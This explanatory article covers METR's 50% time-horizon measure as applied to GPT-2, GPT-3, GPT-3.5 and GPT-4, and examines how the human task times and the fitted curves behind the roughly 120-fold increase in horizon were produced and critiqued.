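# Time horizons for GPT-2 to GPT-4: measuring four language models by the length of task they can complete

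## What a time horizon is, and where GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 stand

The time horizon of an AI model is the length of task that it completes about half the time, where length is the working time a skilled person needs. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, introduced the measure in March 2025 and has since applied it to more than thirty models. The oldest of them, GPT-2, has a horizon of about 2 seconds. GPT-4, released four years later, has a horizon of about 4 minutes.

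GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are language models made by OpenAI. A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. GPT-2 (February 2019) was trained on 8 million web pages and has 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. GPT-3 (May 2020) has 175 billion parameters. GPT-3.5 (March 2022) powered the first version of ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI launched late that year. GPT-4 followed in March 2023, and OpenAI has not disclosed its size.

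### Why one test cannot span the four models

Researchers usually compare models with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which each model's score is the share it gets right. In an interview, AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, METR researcher David Rein described what typically happens to a benchmark. Models do very poorly at first, then improve until the benchmark saturates, meaning that the best models score 100%, or as close to it as errors in the questions allow. The tasks in a benchmark tend to be similar in difficulty, so scores go from very low to saturated over only a short stretch of progress. Rein had worked on GPQA, a set of science questions at roughly doctoral level, and by September 2025 he thought that models had mostly saturated it too.

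It is hard to measure GPT-2 and GPT-4 on the same set of tasks. METR's HCAST tasks cover software, machine learning, security and reasoning, and the shortest take a person about a minute. GPT-3 scored zero on the HCAST tasks that METR gave it, and METR assigned GPT-2 a zero without running it. These scores don't show that GPT-3 is far more capable than GPT-2, or how far either is from GPT-4. On questions easy enough for GPT-2 to get some right, GPT-4 gets nearly all of them right, so its score doesn't distinguish it from a better model.

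Using an easy benchmark for 2019 and a hard one for 2023 doesn't solve this problem, because there is no measure of how much harder the second one is. Some benchmark builders also discard any question that the best current models can answer, so a benchmark's difficulty depends on the year it was made. Rein said that before 2025, people who wanted to see long-term progress compared the difficulty of successive benchmarks by eye, and they disagreed.

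### The definition

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, compare tasks by how long each one takes a person. They assembled 170 tasks, from questions that take a second or two to projects of around 30 hours. Skilled people did most of the tasks while being timed, and researchers estimated how long the rest would take. The team then ran the models on the tasks, about eight times each, and marked every attempt as a success or a failure. For each model, they fitted an S-shaped curve to the results, showing how the chance of success changes as tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon, or simply its time horizon, is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success.

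A time horizon is a prediction from a fitted curve. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* now defines it as the task duration at which an AI agent "is predicted to succeed with a given level of reliability". The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the fitted chance of success is 80%. Kwa and colleagues found that it was roughly a fifth as long as the 50% horizon but grew at almost exactly the same rate.

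According to METR, succeeding "half the time" on tasks of a given length means something between always completing the same half of them and having an even chance on each. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the original tasks. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

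Daniel Filan, who interviewed Rein for AXRP, raised a good objection to measuring tasks by time. Multiplying two two-digit numbers by hand takes a couple of minutes, about as long as solving a simple differential equation takes someone who knows how, yet the equation seems harder. Rein agreed that the scale treats the two tasks alike and said this was intended. Most benchmarks already grade models by how few people can answer the questions, and by that standard models look brilliant while still failing at errands. METR wanted to factor out expertise and measure something closer to the number of steps a task requires, an intuition Rein offered tentatively and called hard to pin down. For the four GPT models, a longer horizon therefore need not mean more knowledge.

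The idea of grading AI by task length is older than METR's paper. Kwa and colleagues trace it to Richard Ngo, who had proposed measuring general AI by the time horizon over which a system outperforms most human experts at most tasks. They also cite Ajeya Cotra and Joseph Carlsmith, whose "bio-anchors" framework for forecasting AI related the computation needed to train a model to the "effective horizon length" of the tasks it would have to do to transform the world. These proposals used the horizon as a theoretical quantity, whereas METR estimated one by running models on timed tasks. METR's claim is much narrower than Ngo's, since it concerns success half the time on one particular collection of tasks.

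### The published figures

METR has measured GPT-4 more than once, so each horizon needs a label showing which version of the measurement it comes from. TH1, the original version from March 2025, uses 170 tasks, and TH1.1, from January 2026, uses 228.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | about 2 seconds | TH1 |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | about 9 seconds | TH1 |
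| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | about 36 seconds | TH1 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 minutes (confidence interval 2.5 to 10.3) | TH1 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes (confidence interval 1.6 to 6.9) | TH1.1, January 2026 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 4 minutes | TH1.1, after the correction of March 2026 |

GPT-4 here means the version released in March 2023. METR also tested a version from that November and got slightly different results. METR used close substitutes for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 because OpenAI had withdrawn the originals.

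GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 have no TH1.1 figures. When METR (2026) announced TH1.1, it explained that running these models again would have required significant changes to the software through which a model uses tools. METR's long-run trend line therefore combines TH1 values for these three models with TH1.1 values for all later ones. The range "2 seconds to 4 minutes" also mixes versions, since the first figure comes from TH1 and the second from TH1.1.

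The last row reflects a curve-fitting mistake that METR corrected on 3 March 2026. METR (2026) reported later that month, in a post on its modelling assumptions, that the mistake had tended to lower the 50% horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones. Lee (2026) read the chart in April for *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* and gave 4 minutes for GPT-4 and about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5. The change for GPT-4 was small, since 3.5 minutes rounds to 4. The TH1 figures for the older models predate the correction, so they are probably a little low as well.

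These changes are all small compared with the width of the intervals. In a 2026 METR note on the method's limits, Thomas Kwa put the usual error at a factor of about two in each direction and complained that readers overstate the precision. For GPT-4, the data support an estimate little more precise than "a few minutes".

### What tasks of these lengths look like

Kwa and colleagues describe example tasks ranging from 3 seconds to 8 hours. The 3-second task is a multiple-choice question about which of the files run.sh, run.txt, run.py and run.md is a shell script (a list of commands for the computer to execute). A 1-minute task is to look up a simple fact on Wikipedia, and a 9-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files for a simulation of moving molecules. A 56-minute task is to write a short program that converts data from one format to another, after inferring the conversion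 rules from example files. The 8-hour task is to speed up a program that tests trading strategies on past data, by writing custom code for a graphics processor. The new version should run 30 times faster and still do everything the old one did.

According to the paper, tasks that take under a minute test knowledge a software engineer would need but don't require independent action. Tasks of around ten minutes resemble the easiest meaningful steps in a real software project. Tasks have to be about an hour long before they could reasonably stand alone as projects with economic value.

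GPT-2's horizon of 2 seconds is just short of the time for the shell-script question. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 lie between that question and the Wikipedia search, and GPT-4 lies between the search and the simulation bug. The first three horizons fall among tasks where the model picks an option or fills in a few words. Kwa and colleagues found that GPT-2 and GPT-3 can do some of these but fail every task longer than a minute, whereas GPT-4 completes the easier of the longer tasks with some frequency. These longer tasks are small jobs that the model must do step by step with tools, so the tasks at GPT-4's horizon differ from those at GPT-3.5's in kind as well as length.

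Rein's example of a middling task is writing a script of 20 or 30 lines to process a small table of data. He estimated, by extrapolating the trend backwards, that models began to manage such tasks around the time of GPT-4. He put the human time at a few minutes for an experienced data scientist and 15 to 30 minutes for someone more junior, which is a wide range given that time horizons are measured by how long tasks take humans.

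### Two misreadings

METR's chart of time horizons against release dates has become famous. According to The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), optimists cite it as evidence that machines will soon be able to do most skilled work, others cite it as evidence that catastrophe is near, and chief executives have changed strategy because of it. MIT Technology Review called it "the most misunderstood graph in AI". METR's staff have made similar comments, and one of them, Sydney Von Arx, told the magazine that people were reading too much into it.

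A model's time horizon is, as Kwa explains it, the amount of human labour, done in sequence, that the model can replace with a 50% success rate. The most common mistake is to read it as the length of time the model can work on its own. METR says that models that succeed usually finish several times faster than a person, in large part because they take fewer actions and often write a program in one go. GPT-2's horizon of 2 seconds is based on how long METR's own employees took to choose an answer, not on how long GPT-2 worked. A horizon doesn't measure endurance either. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems in a row as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could share them out.

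The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so the horizon does not cover intellectual work in general. METR expects horizons in other fields to differ by orders of magnitude. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, acknowledged that METR's researchers had made no claim about tasks in general and blamed the social media posts that did. He also worried that developers may have trained their models on generated software problems, which would make software results overstate the models' ability in other fields. That worry is fair for models of 2025 but applies less to GPT-2, which came out before anyone was building models to do professional software work.

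Even within software, the horizon covers a narrower range of work than it may seem to. METR uses times from people who are competent but new to the task, so a 2-hour task is one that a new hire or a freelance contractor could finish in 2 hours. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time. Lee adds that the tasks are well defined, self-contained and easy to check, unlike much real office work. A person also can't simply hand the job to a model that succeeds half the time. Kwa notes that some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more.

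### From 2 seconds to 4 minutes

If the estimates are right, the horizon grew about 120-fold between GPT-2 and GPT-4. That is nearly seven doublings in 49 months, or about one every seven months, which agrees with the rate that Kwa and colleagues found for 2019 to 2025. They have more confidence in that rate than in the horizon of any single model. Kwa has written that the slope of the trend comes out much the same whether GPT-2's true horizon is 0.5 seconds or 3 seconds.

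He is right about the slope. But the size of this one step depends as much on GPT-2's horizon as on GPT-4's. With GPT-4 at 4 minutes, the step is 80-fold if GPT-2 is at 3 seconds and 480-fold if it is at half a second. A better measurement of GPT-2 could narrow that range, but it would still be unclear whether going from 2 seconds to 4 is as much progress as going from 2 minutes to 4, and whether a ratio between the time needed to choose a file name and the time needed to fix a small bug is meaningful. It is therefore an open question whether "2 seconds to 4 minutes" measures how big the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4 was.

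## How the human time of a task is measured

The horizons of 2 seconds and 4 minutes are lengths of human working time, which METR obtained by timing people on the tasks. Kwa and colleagues call these people baseliners and each timed attempt a baseline. The original measurement used more than 800 baselines, or 2,529 hours of work, nearly all of it on tasks that take minutes or longer. GPT-2 attempted only the 66 shortest tasks, which take a person at most about 30 seconds. Its horizon therefore rests on 249 human attempts, which together can't have taken much more than two hours.

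### Who did the longer tasks, and for what pay

Most of the longer tasks come from HCAST, and METR gave them to outside contractors who worked in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. The contractors had about five years of relevant experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They used the same software platform and tools as the AI agents. METR recorded their screens and audio and reviewed the recordings by hand to prevent cheating. It threw out attempts with problems, such as a contractor using forbidden AI tools.

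Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, a critique of the method, quotes the terms of pay. Contractors earned $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses. A baseliner who completed a task got a bonus of half the hourly rate multiplied by the average time that all baseliners had spent on it. The fastest baseliner also got the full hourly rate multiplied by that average. At a rate of $80 and an average time of one hour, completing the task earns an extra $40 and being fastest earns another $80. A contractor who stretched the job by half an hour would gain $40 in hourly pay but risk losing the $80 bonus.

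Witkin finds it bizarre to pay people by the hour when measuring how long they need, because slower work earns more. Kwa and colleagues worried about the opposite problem, that their scheme gave contractors a reason to guess quickly or give up early on a hard task and move to one where they expected to earn more. Both incentives probably affected different people on different tasks, and the recorded times alone aren't enough to tell which was stronger.

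METR used a different method for its hardest tasks, a small set of machine learning research engineering problems called RE-Bench, and rated them all at eight hours. Baseliners had eight hours to get the best score they could, and the average score of those who spent between seven and nine hours became the pass mark for AI models. These tasks are so far beyond GPT-4's horizon that their rating hardly affects the estimate of that horizon.

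### One number from several attempts

A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times of the people who completed it. The geometric mean of three times is the cube root of their product. If three people finish in 10, 20 and 80 minutes, their ordinary mean is about 37 minutes and their geometric mean about 25, because the slow attempt counts for less. Kwa and colleagues found that completion times were roughly log-normal, so people took twice the typical time about as often as they took half of it. They also found that the geometric mean predicted the models' success better than the ordinary mean did.

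The calculation excludes the many failed attempts. The paper consistently gives 286 successes on the longer tasks, but in different places it gives the number of attempts as 558, about 460 and 454. Depending on which is right, between 51% and 63% of attempts succeeded.

METR left out failed attempts partly because using them would have required far more baselines than it could collect. An attempt that someone abandons after three hours does show that the task would have taken that person longer than three hours. But to use that information, METR would have had to estimate for every task how the chance of success rises with time spent. Many failures also seemed to have causes that don't apply to AI models. Some people lacked the expertise, and others gave up for no clear reason, perhaps because they were bored or interrupted.

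Counting only successes makes tasks look shorter than they are, because people who finish a hard task are more likely to be quick at it, and the average leaves out the slower ones who gave up. The effect is largest on long tasks, where often fewer than half of the baseliners succeeded, and Kwa and colleagues expect their times for these tasks to be underestimates. They also computed a time horizon for the baseliners, using the same method as for the models. It was about 1.5 hours, although a horizon of around eight hours would have been natural because METR paid people for up to eight hours per task. Kwa and colleagues consider the 1.5-hour figure artificially low because of the incentive to quit.

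Some tasks had no successful attempt. For 21 of the 169 tasks in the paper's table of sources, all 21 in HCAST, researchers estimated the human time from times for similar tasks and from test runs that had not followed the strict baseline conditions. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report a larger share of estimated times for TH1.1. People typically made about four attempts at each task, but for 29% of the 228 tasks an expert's estimate replaces measured times, because METR had no valid times or too few successes. The estimates are probably mostly for long tasks, where people fail most, so they should matter more for recent models than for GPT-4.

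### Timing tasks that take seconds

METR's usual setup adds between a few seconds and tens of seconds to each recorded time. This is negligible for an hour-long task, but it is longer than GPT-2's time horizon. METR therefore built a separate web app for the 66 shortest tasks, a set called SWAA (Software Atomic Actions). The SWAA tasks are single-step questions like the shell-script one, and METR employees answered them.

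The app timed each employee from when they finished reading the general instructions until they chose a response, so the recorded time includes reading the question. On multiple-choice questions, employees had one try, to rule out random guessing, and METR used four people's attempts for each question. On fill-in-the-blank questions, employees could keep trying until they got the answer right or skip the question, and METR timed each question three times. METR originally wrote 71 questions and dropped those that more than one person got wrong.

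| | Shortest tasks (SWAA) | Longer tasks (HCAST) |
|---|---|---|
| Human time | 1 to 30 seconds | 1 minute to about 30 hours |
| Who did them | METR employees | Outside contractors |
| Reading general instructions | Not counted | Counted |
| Recalling background knowledge | Little or none needed | Counted |
| Successful attempts | 236 of 249 | 286 of 454 to 558, including RE-Bench |

GPT-2's seconds and GPT-4's minutes thus come from different people working under different rules.

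### Which errors cancel

Some timing errors don't affect the comparison between two models. If METR's baseliners were all slow, so that every task's recorded time was twice what it should be, the models would still succeed and fail on the same tasks, but every horizon would double because the tasks' recorded lengths had doubled. GPT-2's horizon would be 2 seconds instead of 1 and GPT-4's would be 4 minutes instead of 2, so GPT-4's would still be 120 times as long.

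An error that affects short and long tasks differently does change the step. If recorded times are too long by a factor *a* on the tasks that determine GPT-2's horizon and by a factor *b* on those that determine GPT-4's, then

measured step = (*b* / *a*) × true step.

If *a* and *b* are equal, they cancel. If the contractors' times are twice as long as they should be and the employees' times are correct, the true step is 60-fold, or about six doublings instead of seven. The formula is slightly simplified because METR fits GPT-4's curve to all the tasks, including the shortest ones. But GPT-4's horizon depends mainly on tasks that take minutes, so the formula still shows the direction and rough size of each bias.

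### Reading time and failed attempts

The rule about instructions probably matters most. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 baselines. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, baseliners spent between 25% and 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Across all 50, they also spent more than a quarter of their time reminding themselves of things they needed to know, such as how to forward a network port.

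If METR also excluded the time spent reading instructions from the longer tasks, a 4-minute task would become one of 1 to 3 minutes, and the increase in time horizon from GPT-2 to GPT-4 would fall from 120-fold to between 30-fold and 90-fold. This is a rough estimate from a small sample, and it applies a range for tasks of 5 to 15 minutes to slightly shorter ones. Reading instructions could take up an even larger share of a 4-minute task, since reading time doesn't shrink in proportion to the task.

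Understanding the instructions is part of the job, and GPT-4 can fail a task by misreading them. That is a fair reason to count the time spent understanding them, but that time should then be counted for the short tasks as well. Adding only 10 seconds to each SWAA question would make GPT-2's horizon about 12 seconds and the step about 20-fold. That would be a worse measurement, because most of the 12 seconds would have nothing to do with the question. Still, if METR applied the same rule to both sets of tasks, the step would be smaller than the published one, whether or not the rule counted this time.

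Leaving out failures has the opposite effect. Only 13 of the 249 attempts on the shortest tasks failed, so those times would barely change if METR counted failures. The times for longer tasks would increase, and so would GPT-4's horizon, so leaving out failures makes the published step too small. The bias is probably modest at GPT-4's level, because people fail tasks of a few minutes less often than tasks of several hours.

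The rule for fill-in-the-blank questions also makes the step look smaller, since an employee who needs several tries takes longer, which raises GPT-2's horizon. The effect must be small, because few attempts failed and most SWAA questions are multiple choice.

### Contractors and maintainers

METR's employees and its contractors may also work at different speeds. Kwa and colleagues compared two such groups directly, though on another kind of task. They took five real issues (requests to fix or change something) from one of METR's code repositories and treated one of them as two jobs. They recorded how long the METR staff who maintain that code took to resolve each one. Contractors then tried some of the same issues.

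The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. On one issue the maintainer needed 5 minutes and the contractor 81. On another, the times were 20 and 113 minutes, and the contractor's solution still needed changes before anyone could use it, so the real gap was wider than those times. The range comes from four such pairs, which are good evidence that the gap can be large but too few to show its typical size.

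Contractors were slow mainly because they didn't know the project. They had to find out which tools it used and sometimes look up a statistical method. The simplest issue for the maintainers was adding short comments to ten files, which took them under 5 minutes but took a contractor more than an hour and a half.

Kwa and colleagues also ran three AI models from 2024 on these issues: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. None of them completed the comment-writing job in about 30 attempts. That is surprising if it counts as a 5-minute task, because the models usually completed tasks of that length elsewhere, but roughly what one would expect if it counts as a 90-minute task. Across the issues, the contractors' times predicted the models' results reasonably well, but the maintainers' times did not. This supports METR's choice to time people who are new to a task, since a model starting on an unfamiliar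 project is in a similar position. It also means that a task's human time depends on what kind of person is timed.

A similar gap separates a good general programmer from a specialist. Naam writes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR understood that an expert in the relevant field could often finish much faster, by an estimated factor of up to ten. But Kwa and colleagues also mention that their baseliners were probably more skilled than the average software engineer, which would make the recorded times shorter than an average engineer's.

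The factor of 5 to 18 does not apply to the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4. METR designed the HCAST tasks to need little background, unlike the issues from its own repository, so contractors lose less time on them. The advantage of METR's employees should also be small on a two-second question, where much of the time goes to reading and clicking. Still, if METR's employees would have done the few-minute tasks in two thirds of the contractors' time, the step would be 80-fold instead of 120-fold.

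### Witkin's objection to the sample

Witkin mainly objects to who the contractors were and how few there were. The HCAST team says it recruited them primarily through the professional networks of METR's employees. For HCAST as a whole, 140 engineers made 563 attempts, or about four each. The horizon measurement used 286 successful baselines and 97 HCAST tasks, from which Witkin calculates that each task had about three baselines, many of them by the same people. He argues that nobody can generalise from three people in one social network to software engineers, let alone to people in general, and he calls the attempt "unscientific in the extreme".

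His figure of three is a little low because the 21 tasks with estimated times had no successful baselines. The other tasks averaged between three and four successful baselines each. His point about the sample combines two problems that affect the horizons differently.

Each task's human time is noisy because few people attempt the task. One unusually slow baseliner can make a task look twice as long as it is. But if the errors are unrelated from task to task, they partly average out over the whole set. Kwa and colleagues tested the effect of this noise by multiplying every task's time by a random factor drawn from the spread they had seen among baseliners. The noise contributed less to the uncertainty of the trend than the choice of tasks and the limited number of runs did.

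Recruiting from one network could shift all the times in the same direction, and more baselines from the same network wouldn't correct that. This is a serious objection to the claim that GPT-4 can do what takes "a human" 4 minutes. METR responds by narrowing the claim. Kwa and colleagues state that a time horizon is always relative to the skill and background of the baseliners. The objection is weaker for the difference between two models' time horizons, because a bias shared by all the baseliners cancels. Any difference between METR's employees and the people in their professional networks would remain, and Witkin doesn't discuss it.

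Kwa and colleagues had conceded much of the criticism in their list of limitations. They wrote that the times were probably noisy because of the small samples and might also be skewed, and they recommended selecting baseliners more rigorously. In its January 2026 note on the method's limits, METR estimated that different conventions for human times could change horizons by a factor of more than 1.25, but maintained that its own choices were reasonable.

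There is also some evidence that the times, though rough, measure something relevant. Models did worse on tasks that take humans longer, with a correlation of −0.91 between the logarithm of a task's human time and the models' average success rate on it. The times could not predict the models' results this well if they were mostly noise. But the tasks range from about a second to many hours, and over a range that wide, even times that were wrong by a factor of two or three would produce a strong correlation. The correlation is therefore much better evidence for the ordering of the tasks than for the exact length of any one.

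METR's defenders have also pointed out that trends on other benchmarks look similar. Witkin replied, in a comment at Transformer, which published his article, that many of those benchmarks have the same problems or worse. The people who labelled the tasks had often guessed how long each would take.

Kwa and colleagues encountered this problem when they repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug fixes from public software projects with time estimates by annotators. For the easiest tasks, the annotators' estimates were too low compared with how long METR's contractors took. Weak models therefore got horizons that were too short, and progress looked faster than it was. The horizon doubled about every 70 days on that benchmark, compared with 104 days on METR's tasks for models from 2024, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that the annotators' errors explain the gap. If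 the recorded times for SWAA are too short relative to those for HCAST, the measured increase in horizon from GPT-2 to GPT-4 is too large for the same reason.

### The reanalysis of November 2026

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tried to measure how much uncertainty in the human times affects METR's results. The author, who writes under a pseudonym on the forum LessWrong, objected that METR's analysis treats each task's human time as exact, although it comes from a few attempts, leaves out the failures and is sometimes an estimate. The reanalysis carried these uncertainties through to the horizons and the doubling time (how long the best models' horizon takes to double). One person did the work, and AI wrote almost all the code, but the code is public.

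The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons changed more. Including uncertainty about human times widened their confidence intervals by 14%, a small change that suggests the number of baseliners per task isn't the main weakness. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people raised or lowered them by a factor of 2.3, which would put GPT-4's horizon anywhere from under 2 minutes to about 9 minutes.

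Errors common to all tasks cancel, so one would expect the doubling time to be steady. If the systematic error affected only the contractors' times, the increase in horizon from GPT-2 to GPT-4 could be from about 50-fold to about 275-fold. If GPT-4's horizon rose by the full 28% to 47% for failed attempts and GPT-2's did not change, the increase would be between about 150-fold and 175-fold.

A 10% change in the doubling time also has a large effect on the estimated growth. Over the 49 months between the two models, a doubling time 10% longer gives an increase in the horizon of about 80-fold, and one 10% shorter gives about 200-fold. The reanalysis therefore supports the claim that horizons have grown exponentially at about the rate METR reports, but it supports the 120-fold figure much less.

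Stronger baseliners may have done the harder tasks, since METR tried to match people to tasks that suited them. The recorded times for harder tasks would then be shorter than if the people who did the easier tasks had done them, and the error would grow with the length of the task. Suppose the recorded time rises only eightfold whenever the true time rises tenfold. A measured increase of 120-fold would then correspond to a true increase of about 200-fold, and the true doubling time would be about 10% shorter than the measured one. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias without knowing which baseliners did which tasks, and has asked METR for the data.

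## How success rates are turned into a horizon

Once every task has a human time, METR runs each model on the same tasks. It runs each task several times because a language model chooses its words partly at random, so it can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. In the original measurement, a model that took the whole suite made about eight attempts per task, or about 1,360 in total. METR now starts six runs per task.

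### Passes, failures and weights

All the SWAA questions and most of the HCAST tasks are scored pass or fail. The other tasks return a score, and METR sets a pass mark for them that represents human performance. A run that nearly reaches the mark counts the same as one that makes no progress, which lowers the horizons of strong models the most. When Kwa and colleagues gave partial credit instead, the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in their paper, rose from 59 minutes to nearly two hours. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 scored above zero only on SWAA questions, where an answer is either right or wrong.

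Many tasks belong to families of similar tasks, such as making crossword puzzles of different sizes. A model that can make one of these puzzles can probably make another, so METR learns less from sixteen crossword tasks than from sixteen unrelated ones. METR therefore gives each task in a family of *n* tasks a weight of 1/√*n*, so a family of sixteen counts as much as four unrelated tasks. The 66 SWAA questions fall into five families, so they count as much as about 18 unrelated tasks at most.

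The square root is a compromise between treating all tasks equally and treating all families equally. Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, tested this and other choices in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). Dropping the weights changed the horizons by less than 10%.

### The logistic curve

METR then assumes that a model's chance of passing a task depends only on the task's human time, according to the formula

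*p* = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)).

Here *p* is the chance of success and *t* is how long the task takes a human. The model's 50% time horizon is *h*, and its slope, β, sets how quickly its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Because the formula uses logarithms, only the ratio of *h* to *t* matters, so a task twice as long as the horizon has the same chance of success whether the horizon is a minute or an hour.

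The formula is easier to read in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

*p* / (1 − *p*) = (*h* / *t*)^β.

If a task is exactly as long as the horizon, the odds of success are 1 to 1 (a 50% chance), whatever the slope β. If the task is twice as long, the odds are 1 to 2 (about 33%) when β is 1 and 1 to 4 (20%) when β is 2.

METR doesn't know *h* and β in advance. It searches for the pair of values that makes the model's actual passes and failures most probable, which means maximising

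Σ *w* [*S* log *p* + (1 − *S*) log(1 − *p*)].

The sum runs over all the tasks, *S* is the share of its runs on a task that the model passed, and *w* is the task's weight. METR does this separately for each model, so GPT-4's results don't affect GPT-2's horizon.

The fitted curve also gives a horizon for any other success rate *p*:

horizon at *p* = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/β).

The 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β), where *h* is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. It is close to the 50% horizon when the curve is steep and far below it when the curve is shallow.

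### GPT-3.5 as an example

METR gives GPT-3.5 a 50% horizon of 36 seconds and an 80% horizon of 10 seconds. These two numbers are enough to recover the slope. The 50% horizon is 3.6 times the 80% horizon, so 4^(1/β) = 3.6, and

β = log 4 / log 3.6 ≈ 1.08.

On a one-minute task, GPT-3.5's predicted odds of success are (36/60)^1.08, or about 0.58, which is a 37% chance. The curve for GPT-3.5 falls slowly, so on a four-minute task, which is almost seven times as long as the model's horizon, the predicted odds are still (36/240)^1.08, or about 0.13, which is an 11% chance.

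The 37% and 11% are calculated from the formula, not observed. GPT-3.5 passed none of the HCAST tasks, which start at about a minute. The single curve fits badly where the short tasks meet the long ones.

### How this differs from item response theory

Kwa and colleagues adapted their method from item response theory, which examiners use to estimate the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together. A raw exam score depends on which questions happened to be on the paper. Item response theory corrects for this by using everyone's answers to work out which questions are hard. A standard version of it says that a person of ability η answers question *i* correctly with probability

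γᵢ + (1 − γᵢ) / (1 + e^(−(αᵢ + βᵢη))).

In this formula, αᵢ measures how easy the question is, βᵢ measures how sharply it separates strong candidates from weak ones, and γᵢ is the chance of guessing the answer.

METR's biggest change is to set a task's difficulty to the logarithm of the time humans take to complete it, so only the models' abilities and slopes need to be estimated. This is why a horizon is measured in seconds or minutes. Nguyen and Fithian contrast this method with the Epoch Capabilities Index, another measure of AI progress, which estimates difficulty from the models' results. The index can therefore combine many benchmarks, but its scores are harder to interpret.

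METR also gives each model, rather than each question, its own slope, and it sets the chance of a correct guess to zero. Some SWAA questions offer four options, so a model that picked at random would get about a quarter of them right. Kwa and colleagues say that ignoring guesses affects only the horizons of GPT-2 and GPT-3 and doesn't meaningfully change their results. That is true of the trend, but not of GPT-2's own horizon.

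METR takes a task's difficulty from human time, so it must treat all tasks of the same length as equally hard. Jonas Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, measured the error in this assumption by refitting METR's data with a version of item response theory in which difficulty depends on human time plus a separate component for each task. A task one standard deviation harder than usual for its length was as hard for the models as a typical task 4.7 times as long, so some ten-minute tasks are about as hard as typical 45-minute tasks.

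This variation helps explain why METR's curves are so shallow. At any length, some tasks are easy for a model and others are hopeless. As tasks get longer, the hopeless ones become more common, and the model's average success rate declines gradually.

### Confidence intervals

If METR had chosen a different set of tasks, GPT-4 would have a somewhat different horizon. METR estimates how different with a bootstrap, which resamples the data it already has. A computer picks task families at random from the list, allowing repeats, so some families appear more than once and others not at all. In the same way, it then picks tasks within each of those families and runs within each task. It fits the curve to the resampled data and records the horizon. Kwa and colleagues did this 10,000 times to get their 95% confidence intervals.

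GPT-4's interval on TH1.1, 1.6 to 6.9 minutes, is proportionally about as wide as its TH1 interval. The extra tasks in TH1.1 did narrow the intervals for newer models. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. GPT-4's interval probably stayed about as wide because many of the new tasks are far too long for it.

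Resampling the families matters much more than resampling the runs. If runs of the same task were independent, METR's curves would predict that about 60% of the sets of runs are all passes or all failures. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% are. Further attempts at a task usually repeat the result of the model's first attempt, so eight runs on one task give much less information than single runs on eight tasks.

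This is a particular problem for GPT-2, whose horizon depends on the five SWAA families. A resample leaves out any given family more than a third of the time, and GPT-2's horizon then depends on at most four kinds of question. The bootstrap can't account for kinds of question outside the five families, so GPT-2's interval is less reliable than GPT-4's.

### Why METR trusts the slope more than the points

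The intervals are wide, but Kwa and colleagues argue that the errors are highly correlated between models. For example, if METR happened to pick four-minute tasks that are unusually easy for AI, every model that can do tasks of about that length would get too long a horizon. As with slow baseliners, an error that all the models share does not change the slope of the trend line. Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident in the doubling time (212 days, with an interval of 171 to 249) than in any model's horizon.

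Even after allowing for task length, the models tended to do better or worse than expected on the same tasks. The average correlation was moderate, at 0.40, so only part of the error is shared.

The correlation argument is also weaker when two models' horizons depend on different tasks, as those of GPT-2 and GPT-4 do. An easy batch of HCAST tasks would raise GPT-4's horizon without changing GPT-2's. If the two errors are independent and GPT-2's horizon is also uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, the 95% interval for the increase from GPT-2 to GPT-4 is about 45-fold to 320-fold.

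The trend line doesn't narrow this range much. A doubling time of 212 days gives about 130-fold growth over the 49 months between the two models, and the ends of its interval give about 60-fold and 420-fold.

The slope still matters most for forecasting, which was METR's purpose. Kwa and colleagues calculated when models would reach a horizon of one month, starting from OpenAI's o1, which has a horizon of 39 minutes. That date would be 0.6 years later if all horizons were really half as long, but 4.8 years later if the doubling time were twice as long.

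Correlated errors also bear on a complaint in *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a LessWrong post. The post argues that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, is obviously better than GPT-4, but that METR's measure can't distinguish them because their intervals overlap substantially.

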